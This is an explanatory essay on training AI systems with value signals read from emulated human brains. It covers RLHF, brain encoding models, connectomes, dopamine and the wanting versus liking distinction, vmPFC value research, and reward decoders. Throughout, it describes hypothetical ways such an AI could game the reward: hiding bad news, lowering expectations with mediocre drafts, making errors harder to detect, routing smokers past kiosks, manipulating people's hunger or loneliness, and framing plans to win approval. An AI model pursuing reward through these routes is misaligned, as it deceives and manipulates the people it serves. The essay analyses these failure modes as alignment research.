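# Training AI on Value Signals Read from Emulated Brains

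## What it means to read reward from an emulated brain

A whole brain emulation is a computer model that reproduces a particular brain's processing closely enough to behave as that brain would. Nobody has built one of a human brain. If somebody did, its operators could inspect any part of the running brain at any moment, and they might use that access to train other AI systems. The emulated person would look at an AI's work, and the AI would learn from the activity in that person's brain as well as, or instead of, what the person said. The idea combines neuroscience, which studies how brains assign value, with AI alignment, which studies how to get AI systems to pursue what people want.

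Suppose an emulated accountant checks letters that an AI drafts for clients. One letter tells a client that a tax claim has failed. The accountant reads it and says "fine", but the emulated brain circuits that track how good or bad things are register unease. Developers then have to decide whether to train the AI on the spoken answer or on the brain state.

That depends on what the unease is about, and the raw reading could be the same whatever the cause. If the accountant half-noticed a wrong figure and let it pass because forty more letters were waiting, then "fine" misses a real error, and training on the unease pushes the AI to get its figures right. But if the letter is good and the accountant only feels what anyone feels on reading bad news, then "fine" was the correct verdict, and an AI that learns from the unease will learn to soften failures or hide them.

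### How an AI learns from reward

In machine learning, a reward is a number that scores what an AI did. Training makes higher-scoring behaviour more likely, whether or not the score measures anything valuable. The reward is easy to define for a chess program, but nobody can write a formula for a good letter to a client, so developers ask people to judge the letters.

The usual way of asking is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, which goes back to work that Paul Christiano and colleagues published in 2017. The AI writes two answers to the same request, A and B, and a person picks the better one. After many such choices the developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict them. The reward model gives each answer a score r, and training tunes the scores until this formula fits the choices people made:

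$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

Equal scores mean an even chance that a person prefers A. If A scores 1 point higher, the chance is about 73%, and if it scores 3 points higher, about 95%. The developers then use the reward model to train the AI, because it can score millions of answers that no person will read.

A neural reward signal is a number that trainers compute from brain activity and use as reward. It would replace or supplement the person's choice, and the rest of the training process could stay much the same. Trainers would still need a reward model, because even a thousand emulated people could not read everything an AI writes during training, but the model would learn to predict both brain reactions and stated preferences. In *A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, Donoso (2026) proposes using neural reward signals from living annotators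 in brain scanners or electrode caps, alongside their ordinary ratings.

### Encoding models and emulations

Laboratories and journalists use the phrase "digital twin" for two different kinds of brain model, only one of which could ever answer a question about how it is doing.

An encoding model predicts brain activity from what a person sees, hears or reads. Meta's TRIBE models are a prominent example. *TRIBE* (d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues, 2025) trained a network to predict fMRI responses from the internal representations of existing text, audio and video models. fMRI (functional magnetic resonance imaging) measures blood flow and oxygen as a slow proxy for the firing of neurons. The model won the 2025 Algonauts competition for predicting brain responses to films.

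The second version is much larger. *A foundation model of vision, audition, and language for in-silico neuroscience* (d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues, 2026) used more than 1,000 hours of fMRI from 720 people. On the cleanest dataset, the model's predictions for people outside its training data correlated at about 0.4 with the group's average response. This was roughly twice the correlation between the median participant's own scan and that average. One person's scan is noisy, so a good model of the average can be more accurate. Accuracy kept rising with more training data, without plateauing. The researchers could also tune the model to an individual using at most an hour of that person's recordings.

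For reading reward, though, TRIBE v2 has two weaknesses. Its scores are two to three times lower in the structures beneath the cortex than in the cortex, and those structures include several regions that Donoso lists as important for valuation, such as the ventral striatum and the amygdala. As d'Ascoli and colleagues acknowledge, it also treats the brain as a passive observer and does not model one that acts. It might predict the average reader's response to the accountant's letter, but it does not emulate the accountant, who could be asked about the figure.

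Similar models exist for animals. Donoso cites a "twin" of mouse visual cortex by Wang and colleagues (2025), which was trained on natural videos and recordings of neurons in mice watching them. It predicts the firing of neurons instead of blood flow. The human versions will also get more data. In November 2026 Stanford University announced a project to train a model on about 14,000 hours of imaging from roughly 100 people over five years, according to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026). That is about 140 hours per person, compared with an average of about 67 for the four most heavily scanned volunteers in TRIBE v2's data. The Stanford model will still be an encoding model, however good it gets.

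A brain emulation is meant to match a brain's biological components and their internal, causal dynamics at some chosen level of detail, according to the definition that accompanies *The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 launched*, the executive summary of a year-long survey of the field. Its state changes from moment to moment, and it remembers, gets tired, and produces behaviour. Building one requires a wiring diagram, recordings of neural activity, and a simulation that reproduces both.

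Mapping the wiring is the most advanced part of brain emulation. In October 2024, the FlyWire Consortium finished a map of an adult fruit fly's brain, with 139,255 neurons and over 50 million connections. In September 2026, an international team followed with the first complete map of a male fly's central nervous system, described in the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026). Live Science's *New map of a male fly central nervous system* reports that it contains 166,000 neurons. Running a simplified version of such a map is no longer hard. boat.horse's *Fly Rig Anatomy* (2026) documents a hobby project that simulates the whole male nervous system on a home PC, with a webcam for eyes and a small walking machine for legs. On a graphics card, simulating 20 milliseconds of the fly's activity takes about 14 milliseconds.

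Neuroscientists have the computing power to emulate a fly's brain but lack the experimental data, which *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) identifies as the main barrier. No experiment has yet recorded every spike from nearly all the neurons in any animal's brain at once during any behaviour. Most simulations also leave out neuromodulation, the slower chemical signalling that changes how whole circuits respond. This is a particular problem for this proposal because dopamine, the chemical that neuroscientists most closely associate with reward, is a neuromodulator.

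A convincing video proves little about whether a brain has been emulated. In early 2026, Eon Systems, a San Francisco company, announced that it had uploaded a fruit fly, and released footage of a virtual fly walking, grooming and feeding beside a flickering digital brain. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, a critical essay on the announcement, explains that Eon had connected an existing, simplified model of the fly's brain to an existing model of its body. Every 15 milliseconds of simulated time, a few hand-picked neurons sent the body commands such as "forward" or "groom", and controllers that other researchers had already trained handled the movements. A short script that made the fly groom when it met dust, feed when it met sugar and otherwise walk would have produced much the same video. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* reports that Bing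 Wen Brunton's team at the University of Washington then connected a simulated *worm* nervous system to a fly body, trained the link between them, and got a walking fly. Philip Shiu, Eon's head of engineering, agreed that the company's system is not a full copy of a fly.

This matters more for reading reward from an emulation than for most other uses. A firm that only wants its letters checked can use an emulated accountant that behaves correctly, whatever mechanism produces the behaviour. Training an AI on the accountant's unease requires the circuits behind that unease to do in the emulation what they did in the original brain. An emulation could say "fine" at all the right moments without containing those circuits, and behavioural tests, the easiest kind to run, would not detect the difference.

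The at-a-glance summary suggests that emulations of animals with fewer than a million neurons could arrive within the decade, for a few hundred million dollars or less. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, hundreds of thousands of times as many as a fly's, and the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* puts a human emulation "likely a few decades away". *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) estimates that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation. Better AI could speed this up, most obviously by taking over the slow manual correction of wiring maps, but it would not by itself supply the missing recordings.

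### What full access adds

Donoso writes B(t) for everything a person's brain does over time, A(t) for the person's observable actions, and B\*(t) for what instruments record of the brain's activity. Ratings belong to A(t), which is a small part of what the brain is doing. B\*(t) is attractive because it contains things that never show up in A(t), but it is a blurred and partial copy of B(t).

Readings from an emulation don't have this blur, because the computer has to calculate every variable in the model to run it and can log each one. But the emulation still differs from the person it copies, and more logging doesn't reduce that difference.

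Besides reading everything, an operator could save the accountant's complete state just before the letter arrives and return to it, which is perhaps the larger gain. The operator could run the letter once and record the unease, then restore the saved state and run the same letter with the figure corrected, then restore it again and run a version with the wrong figure but good news. If the unease disappears when the figure is corrected, the figure caused it; if it persists until the news improves, the news did. The operator can hold everything else fixed, including the light in the room, the signals from a simulated stomach and the random numbers that drive the simulation's noise, so any difference between runs comes from the letter. A living accountant cannot take this test cleanly because they would have already read the first letter when they read the second.

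Averaging the reactions of many copies also reduces random error. The copies start from the same saved state, and each gets its own random noise. If a single reading has a random error of size σ, the average of n independent readings has an error of σ/√n, so using a hundred copies cuts the error to a tenth. Averaging doesn't remove errors that the copies share. If the original is an accountant who dislikes blunt prose, all hundred copies will dislike it too, and the average will still reflect that dislike.

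The operator could switch a circuit off, replay the moment, and see whether the answer is still "fine." That would test whether the unease contributed to the verdict or only occurred at the same time.

A complete log of the accountant's brain is an enormous table of unlabeled numbers. Somebody still has to work out which of them represent unease, and then whether unease is the right thing to reward or punish. There is also a moral problem. If the emulated accountant has experiences, then the operators are doing something to a person each time they reset or copy the emulation, and a training run might involve millions of resets and copies.

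### Where the idea comes from

The first half of the proposal, using brain activity as the reward, appears in Gwern Branwen's essay *WBE and DRL* (2018), short for whole brain emulation and deep reinforcement learning. Branwen develops a suggestion by the Reddit commenter starspawn0 that AI could learn from recordings of human brains as a rich extra source of data. In one of the several methods Branwen lists, "brain activations are themselves the reward". Branwen thinks this method would be most useful where explicit labels are hard to get, as with moral judgments or feelings of safety and fairness. But the essay presents these methods as an alternative to emulation. The goal is to learn what human brains have in common, and Branwen calls copying one specific brain in some ways the least efficient route to general AI.

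A forum post from around 2021, *Using Brain-Computer Interfaces to get more data for AI alignment*, brought the idea closer to AI oversight. It draws largely on conversations with the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger and suggests that when the overseer, again a living person, judges an AI's output, a device reading their brain could supply a "richer approval signal" than a yes or no.

*NeuroAI for AI Safety*, a roadmap by Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024, revised 2025), discusses all the ingredients of this approach: fine-tuning AI on brain data, inferring the brain's own loss functions (a loss is a reward with the sign flipped), and simulating brains in detail. It lists them separately, with separate purposes, and the simulations are meant to reproduce human minds with their safety-relevant properties rather than to supply scores for another system. The roadmap also cautions against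 copying people wholesale, because a naive copy of the human brain would carry over its biases and capacity for cruelty. A signal from one person's valuation circuits has the same problem on a smaller scale. A related essay in Asterisk, *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, argues that AI research has largely mastered architectures and learning rules while neglecting the choice of training signals, and that the brain probably has many highly specific ones.

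Donoso's paper is the most developed version for living brains, but it too does not involve emulation, since the models Donoso wants to improve are general-purpose ones that do not imitate anyone in particular. Foresight Institute's *Neurotechnology for Safe AI Grant* also separates the two ideas, supporting rough, "lo-fi" brain emulations under one heading and the use of human neural signals in AI training under another. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* mentions that emulations might one day provide a "ground-truth" for human values, but sets the possibility aside. The full proposal, in which an emulated overseer's inner states are used to train a separately designed AI, combines these ideas and does not seem to appear in any single published text.

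The case for reading reward from an emulated brain comes mostly from people who want to use living brains, and it carries over fairly directly. A person who picks answer A over answer B reduces many reactions to one bit, and Donoso suspects that this is partly why AI systems remain imperfectly aligned with human preferences. People also cannot report everything they value. A commenter on the 2021 post imagines scoring an answer separately for approval, cringe, grossness, humour, excitement and so on, and asks who could introspect along fifteen such axes at once, though the reactions are presumably all there in the brain. Donoso also points to evidence that parts of the brain's valuation system operate without voluntary action or intention, and takes this to mean that brain data has a degree of objectivity that ratings lack.

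The argument is weakest on involuntary reactions. They are harder to fake and may well be honest, but the accountant's discomfort at bad news was also involuntary, and it was no guide to the quality of the letter. As for the argument about narrowness, a cheaper alternative is to ask people to rate things from 1 to 10, and the 2021 post itself leaves open whether a brain signal would do much better.

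## Choosing which brain state should count as value

Neuroscientists have found several kinds of brain activity that rise and fall with how good or bad things are for a person, and any of them could be used as a reward. These signals often agree. For example, a hungry person eating a decent meal wants it, enjoys it, values it above the alternatives and approves of eating it. The choice of signal matters when they disagree, and addiction is about the most extreme case.

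Suppose an emulated overseer smokes and wants to quit. An AI proposes two walking routes home. One passes the kiosk where the overseer has bought cigarettes for years, and the other passes a friend's house. The overseer craves a cigarette, no longer enjoys them much, and has promised several people to stop. The part of the brain the trainers measure determines which route earns the higher reward.

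### Dopamine and surprise

In the standard experiment on dopamine neurons, an animal sees a light and gets food a few seconds later. At first the neurons fire when the food arrives. After enough repetitions they fire at the light, and the expected food sets off no extra firing. If the food doesn't come, the neurons go briefly quiet at the moment it was due. This pattern matches a reward prediction error, which is the difference between the reward a brain expected and what it got, including any change in how much later reward it expects. The match is close for at least some dopamine neurons. According to the essay in Asterisk, it helped establish reinforcement learning as a framework for studying both brains and machines.

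If prediction errors are the training reward, consistently good work stops being rewarded. An accountant who gets a flawless letter every day comes to expect one, and the hundredth produces no response. If trainers read the dopamine neurons only when a finished letter arrives, the AI does best by keeping expectations low, for instance by sending a few mediocre drafts before the good one. Trainers could close that loophole by counting every error, including the disappointment at the mediocre drafts. Over a long enough period, the positive and negative errors mostly cancel, leaving the total reward minus whatever the person expected at the start. But then the trainers are measuring reward indirectly, and they still have to decide what the reward is.

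For the smoker, the kiosk is a cue like the light. After years of purchases there, it predicts nicotine, so a route past it triggers a burst of dopamine when the kiosk comes into view, and perhaps as soon as the overseer reads the plan. An AI trained to treat that burst as value would route people past the things they crave.

### Wanting and liking

Researchers long thought dopamine was the brain's pleasure chemical. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge and others tested this by raising or lowering dopamine in animals, then separately measuring how hard the animals worked for a reward and how they reacted when they got it. Rats, like human babies, lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, so experimenters can gauge enjoyment without relying on effort.

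How hard animals work for a reward can change without a matching change in how much they seem to like it. *Reconceptualizing anhedonia*, a review of research on lost pleasure, describes rats with raised dopamine that ran more eagerly towards sweet rewards, ate more and worked harder for food. Blocking dopamine had the opposite effects. Neither intervention reliably changed how much the animals seemed to like the taste. In another experiment, animals whose brains made too much of one dopamine receptor became less willing to work for a reward, but their liking reactions stayed normal.

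Berridge calls these two processes "wanting" and "liking". *The neurophysiological Behavioral Perspective Model of consumer choice* distinguishes "wanting", an urge set off by a cue, from ordinary wanting, a considered desire for a goal that the person could state. It ties the strength of the urge to what the person has learned about the cue and to the current state of the dopamine system. In *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, Berridge describes the "wanting" system as large and robust. "Liking" depends on a few small "hotspots" that are easily disrupted, and Berridge suggests that this may be why intense pleasures are rarer than intense desires. This makes it harder to choose a reward signal, because the system that is easier to find and excite is less connected with enjoyment.

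An AI that maximised "wanting" would make things that are hard to stop using. *The Endogenous Opioid System in Compulsive Eating*, a 2026 review, reports that very tasty food is sometimes most tempting to those who are already full, and that the motivation to eat it can grow without a matching growth in pleasure. Addiction is the extreme case. *Predicting Behavior With Implicit Measures* notes that "wanting" for a drug can stay very high long after the drug has stopped giving pleasure, even though the user recognises the harm.

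Pleasure is a better signal for the smoker, at least in the short term. The smoker gets little pleasure from the stale cigarettes and enjoys the friend's company, so an AI that learned from "liking" would choose the friend's house. But a pleasure reading doesn't account for the health of the smoker's lungs in twenty years. Displeasure is a worse signal, because the first weeks without nicotine are miserable and a cigarette relieves the misery within minutes. An AI that learned to minimise displeasure would count withdrawal against every plan to quit.

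### Value signals in the prefrontal cortex

The candidate that looks most like a ready-made reward is activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC), low in the middle of the frontal lobes, and the neighbouring orbitofrontal cortex, above the eyes. *Evidence for a Common Representation of Decision Values for Dissimilar Goods* (Chib et al., 2009) reports brain scans of people making real purchasing decisions about food, other consumer goods and monetary gambles. Activity in a single area of the vmPFC tracked how much people valued the items in all three categories. The paper describes this as evidence for a "common currency". Reinforcement learning also needs to express the value of different outcomes as a single number.

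Later work broadly supports the finding, but not always the location. A meta-analysis described in *The role of reinforcement learning and value-based decision-making frameworks* found that four regions responded to value across different rewards, but only the vmPFC did so for each type of reward separately. In 2019, *Common neural value representations of hedonic and utilitarian products* reported that goods bought for pleasure and goods bought for use shared a signal in the ventral striatum, which is deeper in the brain.

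*Self-Control in Decision-Making Involves Modulation of the vmPFC Valuation System* (Hare, Camerer and Rangel, 2009) tested whether such a signal includes a person's long-term goals by putting 37 dieters in a brain scanner. Each dieter rated 50 foods for taste and for health. The researchers then picked one food the dieter had rated neutral on both, and asked whether the dieter would rather eat each of the other foods instead, on a five-point scale from "strong no" to "strong yes". At the end, the researchers carried out one of these choices at random, so the dieters had a reason to answer honestly.

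Nineteen of the dieters showed self-control, turning down most of the foods that were tasty but unhealthy. The other 18 chose by taste alone. In both groups, vmPFC activity rose with how strongly a dieter wanted the food and reflected its taste, but it also reflected health only in the self-controlled group. The dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, a region important for working memory and deliberate control, was more active when people resisted temptation. Hare and colleagues concluded that it acts on the vmPFC, through an intermediate region, to bring considerations like health into the value signal.

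If smoking works the same way, the vmPFC of a smoker who is good at resisting would assign the kiosk a lower value, and the vmPFC of one who keeps giving in would not, though the two may want to quit equally badly. The signal would then be least useful for the people who most need an AI's help, because an AI trained on their brains would send them to the kiosk.

The evidence for that contrast has since weakened. *Can we have a second helping?* (Scholz, Chan and colleagues, 2022) repeated the experiment in a preregistered study of 80 people in the Netherlands. vmPFC activity again tracked how much people wanted the food. Only six participants met the original definition of a self-controller, so the team used a looser one that admitted 15. In this group, vmPFC activity during choices reflected health, though the result was barely significant (p = 0.046), and did not reflect taste. The groups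 did not differ significantly in how strongly vmPFC activity reflected health, and the 2009 paper had not reported that comparison.

The dorsolateral result held up less well. When Scholz and colleagues compared the groups across the whole brain, they found *less* dorsolateral activity in self-controllers who were resisting temptation. They could recover part of the original finding by picking the spot with the strongest effect in each person, but the same procedure also produced an apparent self-control effect in white matter, the brain's cabling. *Increased BOLD Signals in dlPFC Is Associated With Stronger Self-Control* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2018), an earlier experiment with 41 young women, supports Hare and colleagues' finding, so the mechanism remains in dispute.

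vmPFC activity does track what people are inclined to choose, and that finding is solid. But trainers can already see what people choose, so the signal is useful only if it adds something, and people may not want what it adds. Tang and colleagues (2014) found that people were poor at judging the calorie content of familiar foods, yet both the amount they would pay and their brain activity tracked the true calorie density. An AI that learned from this activity would steer people towards more calorie-dense food, and a dieter who found out would object.

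The same brain signal can also track different things within a single decision. In *Subjective value then confidence in human ventromedial prefrontal cortex*, Shapiro and Grafton (2020) offered 28 people sums of money that came with painful shocks. While participants considered an offer, vmPFC activity tracked how much they valued it. When they committed to a choice, the activity tracked their confidence in that choice and no longer tracked the offer's value. Trainers who took the reading a few seconds late would therefore reward an AI for its overseer's confidence in a choice instead of the value the overseer placed on the offer.

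The direction of a value signal can differ between species and between neurons. Papageorgiou, Sallet and colleagues (2017), in *Inverted activity patterns in ventromedial prefrontal cortex during value-guided decision-making*, scanned macaques and found that vmPFC activity reflected value, as in humans, but in the opposite direction. A reading method that worked on an emulated monkey might therefore reward the opposite of what an emulated person values. Kennerley, Behrens and Wallis found a similar problem among individual prefrontal neurons. Many encoded the value of the chosen option, but some fired more as value rose and others fired less, so averaging them erased the signal. Neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex encoded a choice's value relative to other recent choices. If a reward came from those neurons, a mediocre letter would score well after a few terrible ones.

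Hayden and Niv (2021), in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, go further and argue that the brain may not normally compute a common-currency value at all. They accept that it can do so when it has to. But activity that correlates with value might really reflect attention, a planned movement or vigour, all of which also tend to increase when something good is on offer. And people sometimes make choices that no such value could produce. A person who reliably picks A over B, B over C, and C over A would need

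$$v(A) > v(B) > v(C) > v(A)$$

which no set of numbers satisfies. Simple rules can produce choices like these. With the "priority heuristic", for example, a person compares two options on one dimension, stops if that settles the matter, and otherwise moves on to the next. Hayden and Niv's own suggestion is that brains often learn directly what to do, without first working out what each option is worth. Zhou, Gardner and Schoenbaum (2021), in *Is the core function of orbitofrontal cortex to signal values*, add that animals can make simple value-based choices without the orbitofrontal cortex, which may instead represent how a task is structured and what is likely to happen next.

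Walasek and Brown (2023), in *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice*, give the example of a university choosing between two job candidates. One scores 62 on a measure of research citations and 4 out of 10 for teaching, and the other scores 40 and 7. Walasek and Brown argue that there is no deeper scale that determines whether 22 points of citations outweigh 3 points of teaching. The selectors have to decide which kind of value governs the choice. If Walasek and Brown are right about choices in general, then a trainer who extracts a single number from the smoker's brain is deciding, rather than discovering, how much relief from craving is worth a year of life.

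### Error signals

A brain also detects errors, as the accountant's may have done with the half-noticed figure. Detecting an error differs from being displeased by it, since a person can spot a misprint without minding it.

Songbirds are one of the clearest examples. A young bird memorises an older bird's song and then practises it thousands of times. As the Asterisk essay describes, dopamine neurons in its brain respond to whether each note was closer to the memorised song or further from it. So the signal depends on an internal standard and doesn't require food or any other outside reward. In the prefrontal cortex, Kennerley and colleagues found neurons that encode reward prediction errors in the anterior cingulate cortex but not in the orbitofrontal cortex, so at least some error signals are in a different region from nearby value signals.

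This may be the most useful signal on the list for checking work. An AI that learned to avoid setting it off would make fewer mistakes that its overseer can detect, but it would also learn to make the remaining ones harder to detect, because undetected mistakes aren't penalized. Avoiding errors is also only a small part of what makes work valuable, since an AI could do it by producing nothing.

The birds' error signals also depend heavily on circumstances. When a male sings to a mate instead of practising alone, the same circuits suppress them, however well or badly he sings. Something similar could happen to the smoker. On an ordinary evening, stopping at the kiosk clashes with the resolution to quit and might produce a strong error signal. After two drinks with friends who smoke, the smoker may not have the resolution in mind, and then smoking would violate no standard and produce no error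 signal.

### Considered approval

When asked to think it over, the smoker picks the friend's house. This considered choice is the only candidate that reflects the craving, the stale cigarettes, the promises and the smoker's lungs together, and it comes closest to what people usually mean when they say what they value.

Considered approval is also the hardest state to locate, because it has no signature as well studied as dopamine bursts or vmPFC activity. The closest is the dorsolateral activity in the dieting experiments, but that part of the findings replicated badly. Even if it had replicated well, it would show only that someone is exercising control, not what they approve of.

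The brain may not represent how much a person values something until the person is asked. Hayden and Niv draw on the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic, who argued that people construct many preferences at the moment of choice rather than retrieving them from memory. This would explain why people's answers depend on how the question is asked. If approval works the same way, trainers can't skip the overseer's deliberation and read off its result. They would have to run the emulation until the overseer reached a judgment, and the overseer could then just report it. A brain reading might still show whether the overseer thought about the question at all, which would be useful to know when the overseer has a long queue to review.

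An AI that maximised considered approval, meaning what people approve of on reflection, would mostly bring about things people endorse, but it would also get good at presenting its plans in whatever way wins endorsement. Even without such persuasion, there is a problem, because people approve of many things they don't enjoy. Someone might approve of running before breakfast, learning Portuguese and calling their aunt without enjoying any of them, and an AI with no other signal might fill all their free time with such activities.

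### Would a high-reward life be a good one?

In *AI Alignment and Human Reward* (2021), the philosopher Patrick Butlin offers a way to judge such candidates. He starts from the idea that AI systems should learn what people value, and asks which of the many ways people value things should be the target. A target is suitable only if a life that scored highly by that measure would be good *for the person living it*.

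Butlin applies the test to human reward functions. He uses the term for a person's innate disposition to treat some things as good and others as bad when learning what to value. Food, sex and some social contact count as positive, and injury and illness as negative. Ice cream, books and particular friendships aren't in the function, because people have to learn to value them. The reward function is fundamental in the sense that people develop all these other values from it, and would have developed different ones in different circumstances.

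Butlin assesses a high-reward life against a list of things that philosophers often consider good in themselves, including pleasure, happiness, friendship, virtue, knowledge and achievement. Such a life would have plenty of food and little physical suffering. If strong social rewards require real friendships and family relationships, it would have those too. Knowledge and achievement seem most likely to be missing, but Butlin sees reason for optimism because psychologists argue that people are intrinsically motivated to learn, explore, play and achieve goals. Some AI researchers explain part of this motivation by proposing that progress in learning is itself rewarding. If so, a life full of reward would also involve learning and growing skill.

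These hopes depend on reward being hard to get without the good things that normally produce it. That was probably true for most of human history, but an AI that optimises for reward would search for exceptions. A tireless artificial companion might provide the social reward without the friendship, and many mobile games already give players a sense of steady progress while they achieve very little.

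Butlin also gives three reasons for pessimism. One concerns where the agent ends and its environment begins. In standard reinforcement learning, the reward reaches the agent from outside. People instead receive sights, tastes and smells, and their own brains have to infer from these how good things are and generate a reward signal. The computer scientist Andrew Barto concludes that the learning agent is something like a homunculus inside the mind, with the rest of the brain as part of its environment. On this view, electrically stimulating the right part of the brain would give a person a high-reward life. Anyone who takes a reward from inside an emulated brain implicitly adopts Barto's boundary.

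Another reason is that nobody knows exactly how pleasure relates to reward. If they are the same thing, any sufficiently pleasurable life scores highly, including one spent in the Experience Machine, a device in Robert Nozick's 1974 thought experiment that could give people whatever experiences they liked while their bodies floated in a tank. Many philosophers judge that such a life would not be good, and Butlin takes this as a warning against any target that would score it highly. If pleasure is only a signal of reward, or one kind of reward among several, a very pleasurable life need not score highly. Berridge's experiments make it harder to defend the view that pleasure and reward are the same, since animals can work hard for things they don't especially like.

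The last reason is that humans may not have a single reward function for the AI to learn. Psychologists widely accept that people learn values through more than one system, and if those systems use different reward functions, none of them alone is the person's reward function. Reinforcement learning might also be a poor model of human choice altogether, in which case there would be no reward function to learn.

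Innate reward therefore passes Butlin's test only under favourable assumptions, and considered approval seems to do better, at least in the smoker's case. But the test concerns a person's own life, and most emulated overseers would judge work meant for somebody else. Even an excellent guide to what is good for the accountant could be useless for judging what is good for the client.

### Why brain reward is hard to treat as one function

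Designers of AI systems usually write reward as a function R(x), so the same outcome x always gets the same reward. In the brain, reward also depends on the person's state s, which is always changing, so the function becomes R(x, s).

Much of the variation comes from satiation. Hunger works largely by making food more attractive, according to Berridge, and the attraction normally fades as a person eats. Company seems to follow a similar pattern. The Asterisk essay cites work from Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard that identified circuits in the mouse hypothalamus through which isolation creates an unpleasant state, something like loneliness. This state makes the mice seek each other out and interact more when reunited. An AI can exploit this by changing s instead of improving x. It can raise R by serving dinner late or by keeping friends apart for a week before a party.

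The function also has many parts, even in small animals. A fruit fly has about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron. Each kind responds to its own mix of conditions and signals to a different compartment of the fly's learning centre. Humans presumably have more, with separate rewards for warmth, play, exploration and bonding. These don't all rise and fall together, so any total depends on how somebody weights them.

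The triggers of a brain state also change over a person's lifetime. A baby laughs at tickling and peekaboo, and an adult laughs at a colleague's awkward silence. Puberty makes whole categories of experience rewarding for the first time. A smoker who now craves a cigarette at the sight of a kiosk would have been indifferent to it at fifteen, before the first cigarette.

The operators of an emulation can hold s constant by starting every reading from the same saved state, which makes the reward a fixed function. But that function reflects only what one person valued at one moment, when they might have been slightly hungry or two hours past their last cigarette. The operators could instead average over many saved states, and would then have to decide which moods, appetites and ages to include.

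### Innate drives or learned values

One response to this variety is to look for its source. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, argues in *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* that every human desire, including the desire for compassion or justice, comes directly or indirectly from innate drives centred on the hypothalamus and brainstem. In *Big picture of motivation*, he divides the brain into a "Learning Subsystem" and a "Steering Subsystem". The Learning Subsystem, which includes the cortex and striatum, starts out knowing almost nothing and learns from experience. The Steering Subsystem is mostly fixed by the genes and produces the reactions and rewards that direct this learning.

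This view has to explain how a fixed set of instincts can respond to things that didn't exist when those instincts evolved. Suppose a scientist makes a mistake in front of a colleague they admire, and feels ashamed. The hypothalamus has no concept of a scientist or of admiration. Byrnes proposes that circuits called Thought Assessors link such concepts to innate reactions. Each one starts with inputs from many neurons in the Learning Subsystem and learns to predict one particular reaction, such as crying, getting goosebumps or fleeing. Inputs that don't improve the prediction lose their influence. Eventually the mere thought of the colleague can set off the reaction. Byrnes suspects that a human brain has hundreds or thousands of these assessors. One of them would predict how rewarding a thought is overall, and its output is the obvious choice for a trainer who wants a single number.

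Some evidence fits the theory. A 2023 *Nature* paper by Fei Chen and colleagues, which the Asterisk essay discusses, found that a disproportionate share of the mouse brain's distinct cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, as one would expect if evolution had written many specific rules there and left the cortex to learn. But researchers have not validated the theory's details, and Byrnes describes his own account of how the social drives work, *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026), as a sketch. Byrnes is also asking a different question, which is what drives to build into a future brain-like AI. *Two subsystems* points out that its programmers could include human drives, such as kindness to friends, or drives no animal has, such as one to predict stock prices. Knowing which drives produce kind people might help programmers choose, even if nobody should maximise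 the drives themselves.

The opposing view is that adult values differ from the rewards that formed them. Quintin Pope and Alex Turner call their version shard theory. *The Shard Theory of Human Values*, a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, gives the example of someone whose reward circuits respond when a friend smiles. The brain strengthens whatever thoughts led up to that moment, such as the decision to visit or to tell a joke. After enough such moments, the person has a "friendship-shard", an influence on decisions that becomes active when the friend is around. It pushes the person to spend time with the friend rather than to seek reward as such. On this account, a person's values are a collection of such influences, each tied to its own circumstances, so reading the reward circuits captures the process that built the values but misses the values themselves.

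Both sides agree that reward shapes learning, and even in Byrnes's theory, Thought Assessors make the signals in an adult brain reflect decades of experience. They disagree about whether a complete account of the drives would tell you what an adult values. For the smoker it probably wouldn't. The wish to quit comes from a father's cough, an article about arteries and a promise to a daughter, and someone with the same drives but a different history might not have that wish. Byrnes could reply that the cough and the promise only have force because they connect to innate fear and innate affection. That may well be true, but it only explains how the smoker came to want to quit. To reward an AI for helping the smoker quit, the trainers would also need to read the learned parts of the brain, which hold the smoker's associations with the father and the daughter.

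## Extracting a reward number from the emulation

Whichever state the trainers settle on, they have to boil the emulation's unlabelled log down to one number per letter. The usual tool is a decoder, a model that estimates a mental state from brain activity. Most decoders are simple. They multiply each measurement x by a weight w and add up the results:

$$\hat{v} = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n$$

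In a brain scan, each x is the activity in a small cube of tissue. In an emulation, it could be the firing rate of one neuron. *Precision Imaging for Intraindividual Investigation of the Reward Response* computes reward scores from scans in two ways. The first averages activity over the ventral striatum, giving equal weight to each cube inside that region and zero weight to those outside it. The second measures how closely the scan matches a "signature" of reward, a map of weights that earlier researchers had fitted and validated.

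### Fitting and testing a decoder

Full access makes the fitting harder in one respect. Suppose the trainers log a billion neurons but have only 10,000 letters with a known level of unease. Infinitely many sets of weights will generally match all 10,000 labels exactly, and most will be useless on the next letter. So the trainers first have to narrow the search to circuits plausibly linked to the state they want to measure. Picking a neighbouring circuit can change what the number means. In *Evidence for model-based encoding of Pavlovian contingencies in the human brain*, the accuracy of a value decoder tracked people's liking ratings more closely in the ventral striatum than in the nearby body of the caudate. Activity in the caudate instead predicted which item was coming.

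Operators then need the labels, and the obvious way to get them is to ask the overseer. With an emulation, they can copy the accountant's state halfway through a letter, ask how uneasy the copy feels, and let the original carry on without hearing the question. But a decoder fitted to those answers learns to predict what the accountant would say. Unless it also detects unease that the accountant wouldn't report, its only benefit is that operators don't have to ask each time.

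Labels can also come from behaviour. *NeuRL* (2022) infers a subject's reward from their behaviour, fits a map from recorded spikes to that reward, and uses the map to decode new recordings. Labels can also come from events, if trainers assume that winning money is good and losing it is bad. Each kind of label builds in an assumption about value that the decoder will reproduce.

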